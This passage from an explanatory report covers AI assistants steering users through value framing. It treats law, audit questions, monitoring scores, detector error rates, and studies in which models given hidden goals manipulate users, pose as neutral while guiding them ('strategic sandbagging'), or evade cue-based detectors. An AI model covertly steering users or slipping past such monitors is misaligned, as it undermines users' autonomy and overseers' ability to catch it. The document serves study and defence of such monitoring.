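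### European and US law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

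In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains that a system can be purposefully manipulative even if its provider didn't intend it to be, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. So the word "purposefully" doesn't necessarily exclude default emphasis, although it seems to. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

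The conditions on behaviour and harm are harder for a framing case to meet. Amsalem and Zoizner found that frames had a negligible average effect on behaviour, and a slightly different opinion about street cameras is hardly a significant harm. Even the camera company's covert steering might therefore be lawful under Article 5, although it could break advertising or consumer protection law. The Act does not specify whether many small shifts in political opinion could together amount to significant harm.

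A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts.

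The order is stricter than Article 5 in one respect, because it doesn't require harm. But it applies only to federal purchases, and its ban on encoding judgments doesn't cover default emphasis that the developer didn't encode intentionally. It also doesn't define neutrality between values, so someone would still have to decide whether a preference for safety over privacy is ideological.

| Rule | Requested argument | Default emphasis | Covert steering | Borrowed values |
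| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Generally allowed | A fault | Unclear: broad latitude for developers, but no manipulation | A fault if the model infers the viewpoint; unclear if a developer requests it |
| Anthropic's constitution | Generally allowed | Conflicts with balance, but probably isn't deception | Forbidden if it turns Claude against users' interests or bypasses their reason | Appeals must be accurate, relevant and fit to disclose |
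| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not prohibited | Prohibited only if manipulative and significantly harmful | Same conditions | Same conditions |
| US federal purchasing rules | Allowed | Not covered by the ban on encoding judgments if unintentional | Forbidden if ideological and undisclosed | Forbidden if ideological and undisclosed |

### Questions for an assessor

1. Does the user know who chose the conclusion and the values, and could they easily find out? This comes from Susser and colleagues' account. For default emphasis, the assessor should ask whether users could discover the pattern without an audit.

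2. Did users weigh the value, or did it just come to mind? This comes from the bypassing account. Users who weighed it should be able to explain why it matters here and what counts against it.

3. Do the people who wrote the instructions believe that the value deserves this much weight? Noggle's account depends on the answer. Internal documents are better evidence than the assistant's text.

4. What explains the choice of value? On Klenk's account, it is a bad sign if the assistant would have switched to another value as soon as that one worked better.

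5. Can the user hear an equally strong reply? The defence of ordinary political argument relies on one.

6. Who knows about the emphasis, and what have they done about it? This decides whether an accident of training has become the kind of indifference Klenk describes.

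## Monitoring a deployed assistant and responding to what is found

An assistant's framing can change after an audit without anyone deciding to change it, because the developer updates the model, operators write new instructions and users bring new topics. Monitoring means repeating the audit's measurement on real conversations.

Value detection can provide one sign of manipulation. If an assistant that used to discuss street cameras in terms of safety, privacy and cost starts to focus almost entirely on safety, an operator may have told it to. But the shift could also have an innocent cause, such as a run of burglaries that has users asking about crime. The monitor can flag the shift for people to investigate, but it cannot identify the cause.

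### The monitoring procedure

Anthropic has proposed measuring Claude's values before and after each release to catch unexpected shifts. Its method for comparing models covers much of what would be needed to monitor political framing, but it lacks human review and a comparison with an expected emphasis.

1. Sample conversations at random within each topic, and protect users' privacy. Software should strip out names and other identifying details before anything else happens. Staff should normally see counts and summaries instead of transcripts, and the monitor should discard groups so small that a count could identify someone. Anthropic's tool writes a short description of how Claude expressed each value, so researchers can see what kind of behaviour lies behind a number.

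2. Label the assistant's value appeals and the user's separately. Otherwise, an assistant that answers a question about safety looks the same as one that brings up safety unprompted. The labels should also record which conclusion each appeal supports.

3. Compare the assistant's emphasis with what the topic and the request would lead one to expect. A request for the best case for cameras should produce a one-sided answer.

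4. Look for one-sidedness across many conversations.

5. Send unusual patterns to human reviewers, along with the operator's instructions, a list of recent changes to the model, and a random sample of conversations that includes unflagged ones. The reviewers can then ask the questions that separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

### A one-sidedness score

For an issue on which two values compete, a simple score is:

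one-sidedness = (appeals to safety − appeals to privacy) ÷ (appeals to safety + appeals to privacy)

The score runs from −1, when every appeal is to privacy, to +1, when every appeal is to safety. The counts below are invented and cover appeals in the assistant's own voice. The expected scores come from a set of answers to the same questions, and a panel of supporters and opponents of the cameras had approved those answers as fair.

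| What the user raised | Safety appeals | Privacy appeals | Score | Expected score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 480 | 120 | +0.60 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Privacy | 90 | 210 | −0.40 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Neither | 420 | 180 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| All conversations | 990 | 510 | +0.32 | | |

The assistant behaves much as expected when users say what they care about, but when they don't, it favours safety considerably more than the panel did. This is the pattern to send for review. If the 600 appeals in that row came from 300 conversations, and each conversation counts as one independent observation, the margin of error is about 0.10, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

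The overall score of +0.32 is much less useful. If twice as many users asked about safety next month, the score would rise to +0.40 even if the assistant treated each kind of user as before.

One-sided answers can also cancel out in an average. Suppose one assistant appeals once to safety and once to privacy in every answer, while another appeals only to safety in half of its answers and only to privacy in the other half. Both average 0, but every answer from the second is one-sided. The monitor should also average the size of each answer's score, ignoring its sign, which gives 0 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

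Neither version of the score would detect the campaign group using its users' own values to argue for the cameras, but the conclusion labels would. If most appeals support the cameras whichever value the user raised, the assistant is changing its reasons to suit the user but not its conclusion.

### Why most flags can be wrong

It is tempting to have software judge each conversation and report the manipulative ones. Suppose 1% of conversations contain covert steering, and a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

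| | With covert steering | Without | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are right. The detector is fairly accurate, but innocent conversations outnumber those with steering 99 to 1, so most of the flags are false alarms. If steering occurred in one conversation in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. At the original rate of 1%, half the flags would be right if the detector wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of innocent conversations.

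Running a second detector on the flagged conversations would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 64 correct flags and about 25 wrong ones. But two language models are likely to misclassify the same conversations, such as one containing a fair answer about a violent crime.

Real detectors have similar difficulties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used a language model to find eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. 93% of the model's flags were right on clear examples, compared with 70% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Human experts reviewed a few of the hard cases and agreed with the model only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's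 alpha of 0.15). They agreed with laypeople slightly less than expected by chance.

Long conversations make false alarms more likely, because each reply is another chance for one. In simulated conversations where the assistant's only task was to help someone reach a decision, the DeepMind detector found cues in 1.9% of replies. If all of these detections were false alarms and occurred independently, about 9% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

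The number of flags across many conversations is more reliable evidence than any single flag. Suppose covert steering triples, from 1% of conversations to 3%. The number of flags in a sample of 10,000 then rises from 575 to 725, whereas chance alone would seldom change it by more than about 65. The monitor has detected a real change, even though two thirds of the flags are still wrong and no single flag is enough to conclude with confidence that the assistant steered a user. Combining results across conversations also helps detect value-laden framing, because a lean may not be visible in any single answer.

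But this works only if the detector's error rates stay the same. If an update changed the assistant's style so that the detector wrongly flagged 6.5% instead of 5% of conversations without steering, the count would rise to about 724 with no increase in steering. Reviewers therefore need to label a fresh random sample by hand whenever the count changes. Steering aimed at a small group may also not show up in the aggregate count, so users still need a way to report a conversation that seems wrong to them.

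### A detected cue is not a measured effect

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether manipulative cues correlate with changes in people's beliefs and behavior. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100, then either discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with written arguments. Afterwards they rated their position again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

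Every participant was given a one-sided case. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and told it to use specific manipulative cues with some participants and not to deceive anyone or make things up with others. The cards also favoured one side. On police use of live facial recognition, the cards in favour were mostly about catching criminals and finding missing people, while those against included privacy and free speech.

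The researchers looked for cues only in the conversations about public policy. Their published counts give these results:

| Public policy | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated to the promoted side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

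The share of replies with cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but this made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to sign, though donations did not differ significantly. In the other two subjects, the model told to use cues had a larger effect than the other version on some measures, such as how many people switched their preferred supplement.

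People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The associations don't prove that fear appeals backfire, because the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of associations they tested.

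So an assessor who counted cues would have greatly overestimated the difference between the two versions of the model in their effect on people's opinions. Counting cues can also underestimate influence. More than 90% of the replies from the model with only a hidden goal contained none of the eight cues, yet that model still influenced people more than the cards did. The same caution applies to the one-sidedness score, which describes only the assistant's text. Results from one country also may not apply in another, since outcomes in India differed from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

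### What other detectors look for

The safety answer about street cameras gives the user four correct facts in a calm tone. It has none of the signs that most manipulation detectors are built to find, such as flattery, threats or a deadline.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) defined 15 manipulation strategies, including inventing facts, faking authority, creating dependency and emotional blackmail. They had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, giving each model a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. Another model scored each strategy from 0 to 10. The most common strategies were not the most damaging. Excessive flattery was common, but invented facts and fake authority were associated with a much steeper fall in the simulated user's resistance for each point scored.

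This scoring would be risky in a monitor. The judge was told that even one extra sympathetic sentence could be manipulation, and not to "give 0 lightly". That makes sense when every model has a hidden objective, but it would produce many false alarms in ordinary conversations. The judge's scores correlated at 0.46 with human annotators' scores, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The evidence of harm is also weak, because GPT-4o both played the user in every conversation and judged how far that user had given in.

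The CogManip strategy closest to value framing is "strategic sandbagging", in which an assistant poses as neutral while guiding the user to a conclusion. The judge could identify it partly because it read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies. The judge might catch the camera company's assistant if the goal of winning support appeared in that reasoning. It would probably miss an assistant that stresses safety out of habit, because its reasoning would contain no plan to persuade.

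*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a more transparent approach. Its software scores a text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness, urgency and propaganda, using 55 features based mostly on word lists and simple rules. For example, a percentage counts as evidence and "immediately" counts as urgency. When people compared texts with high and low scores on a dimension, they agreed with the software's ordering 86% of the time. But the scores predicted persuasion well on only one of four datasets. They correctly predicted which of two arguments was more convincing 78% of the time in that dataset and 59% of the time in another, where guessing would be right about half the time.

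None of the 15 dimensions covers appeals to values, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that implicit framing is underrepresented. The safety and privacy answers about cameras use the same figures in the same tone, so they would probably get similar scores. The index is therefore a poor detector of value frames, but researchers could use it in experiments to confirm that two versions of an answer differ little in anything except the value they appeal to.

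### Showing users the tactics

Detectors can also warn users during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such an interface with 488 Americans. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief or choice. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on each manipulative reply that classed it as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden motive it might serve.

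People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People who saw the tags also trusted the chatbot's intentions less than people who didn't (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0), but were about as confident in their final beliefs. The interface revealed the chatbot's motives, so the result fits the earlier finding that warnings about motives work better than general ones.

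However, the researchers had the chatbot plan its tactic and motive before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan rather than detecting tactics in the text. When they tried to infer the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with human labels barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment therefore shows how nearly perfect information can help users. A real product would show many false tags, and users might learn to ignore the tags or start to distrust good advice.

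| Detector | What it examines | Would it catch a calm, accurate, one-sided value frame? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's eight cues | Replies | No |
| CogManip's 15 strategies | Replies and private reasoning | Only if the reasoning reveals a plan |
| Persuasion Index | Words and phrases | No |
| Smith and colleagues' interface | The chatbot's own plan | Only if the plan names it as a tactic |
| Value detection with a baseline | Value appeals across many conversations | Yes, but not whether it is manipulative |

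Value detection would in turn miss flattery and false urgency, so a developer needs both kinds of monitor and a separate check of the facts.

### Changing the assistant

If the reviewers confirm that an assistant favours safety when users haven't mentioned it, the easiest response is to change its standing instructions. Yue and colleagues instructed two models to prioritise objectivity, completeness and user autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for creating dependency fell by 1.4 points out of 10 and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0, and simulated users resisted the model better. But its scores for blurring concepts and posing as neutral rose. The same instructions hardly changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. An instruction can therefore replace an obvious problem with a subtler one. Yue and colleagues did not test value emphasis.

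Retraining could produce a more lasting change, but there is less evidence for it. Anthropic thinks its decisions about Claude's character probably contribute to the differences between its models, but it has not traced any difference to a particular decision. It suggests adjusting training or instructions and then measuring whether the values change as intended. Retraining is also expensive and could have side effects. For example, a model rewarded for a one-sidedness score near zero might learn to add a sentence about privacy to every answer. The developer should therefore measure other topics as well as the one that prompted the change.

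### Presenting several values

An assistant could also discuss several values in its answer, for example by explaining how the cameras would affect safety, privacy and public spending. The experiments on competing frames give this remedy the best indirect support, provided the assistant makes an equally strong case for each value.

The main drawbacks are blandness and false balance. Someone who asks how far car thefts fell wants a number, and three paragraphs of competing principles would get in the way. Claude users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models.

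False balance arises when the assistant treats a factual question as a dispute about values. If the number of assaults did not change on streets with cameras, the assistant should say so, even if that weakens the safety argument for cameras. Balance between values means explaining fairly why people weigh the same facts differently. It doesn't require the same number of facts for each side, or presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Someone also has to decide which values to include. An answer that covers safety, privacy and cost still leaves out whether the city would put the cameras mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

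### Telling users about the frame, or asking them

The assistant could instead state its frame, for example by saying, "This answer concentrates on safety. Privacy and cost also matter to many people in this debate." This adds a sentence or two and leaves the user free to ask for more. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that specific explanations can help, but their chatbot was pursuing a harmful goal. They didn't test a statement about emphasis in an accurate answer, which would give users much less reason for suspicion. Such a notice could also become so familiar that users stop reading it.

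The notice must also be accurate. Models' stated values match their advice only loosely, so a model may misdescribe its own framing. Basing the notice on the monitor's measurements would be safer, at least for topics on which the model is known to lean.

Asking users which values matter to them leaves the choice to them. Some people volunteer this anyway. In 12% of messages from participants who saw Smith and colleagues' tags, the person objected that the advice didn't fit their situation or values, and in about 5% they asked for another perspective. But in 39% they continued the conversation without resistance, so an assistant that waits for objections will hear from only some users.

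Asking users about their values also has drawbacks. It delays the answer, and people may not know which values are relevant until they have read about the issue. A resident who names safety may never have considered what the police do with the recordings, and won't find out if the assistant then writes only about safety. Users' replies would also be very useful to a campaign that wanted to tailor its arguments.

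The best fix probably depends on what caused the lean. If an operator's hidden instruction caused it, the developer should make the operator remove or disclose the instruction, since adding a paragraph about privacy wouldn't tell users who is steering them. If the assistant leaves out important arguments, it should include them. If it mildly emphasizes one side of an open question by default, a reasonable first attempt would be to answer what the user asked, then add the strongest consideration they haven't mentioned. The developer can test this by randomly assigning consenting users to the old or new version and comparing their attitudes and the range of considerations they mention.

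### Whose values the monitor enforces

A monitor's owner chooses the list of values, the expected scores and the size of difference that counts as a problem. As with the baseline in an audit, these choices can determine whether the monitor reports a bias. If a police department took an expected score of +0.70 from its own briefing papers, the invented assistant, which scored +0.40, would appear to favour privacy by 0.30. The department could then demand more appeals to safety and call the change a correction of bias. A civil-liberties group could likewise choose a low expected score and demand more appeals to privacy.

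Definitions of manipulation can have the same effect. One of DeepMind's eight cues is creating doubt about information from other people or institutions, including the news media. Manipulators do use this tactic, and in the policy experiments it was associated with greater persuasion. But an assistant that correctly points out an error in a police report also gives its user a reason to doubt an institution. A monitor that applied the definition loosely would discourage accurate criticism, which a government that disliked criticism might welcome.

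Even a well-meaning owner can impose too much uniformity. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation in Claude's values between languages is desirable, and that deciding would mean weighing the perspectives of the people who speak those languages. An owner who set a single expected score for every country would be making that decision without consulting them.

Labelling users' values also creates a record of their political beliefs. The owner of a database showing which users care about freedom and which care about order could use it for advertising, campaigning or surveillance. The monitor should therefore count the labels within each group and then delete the individual labels.

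To limit these risks, the owner can publish the values, baselines and thresholds before collecting data, and let outsiders with opposing views recalculate the scores using other baselines. It can also publish what it changed in response to each finding. Most importantly, a high score should trigger a review, never an automatic correction. Reviewers need to be able to conclude that the assistant was right to stress safety, or that the expected score was wrong.
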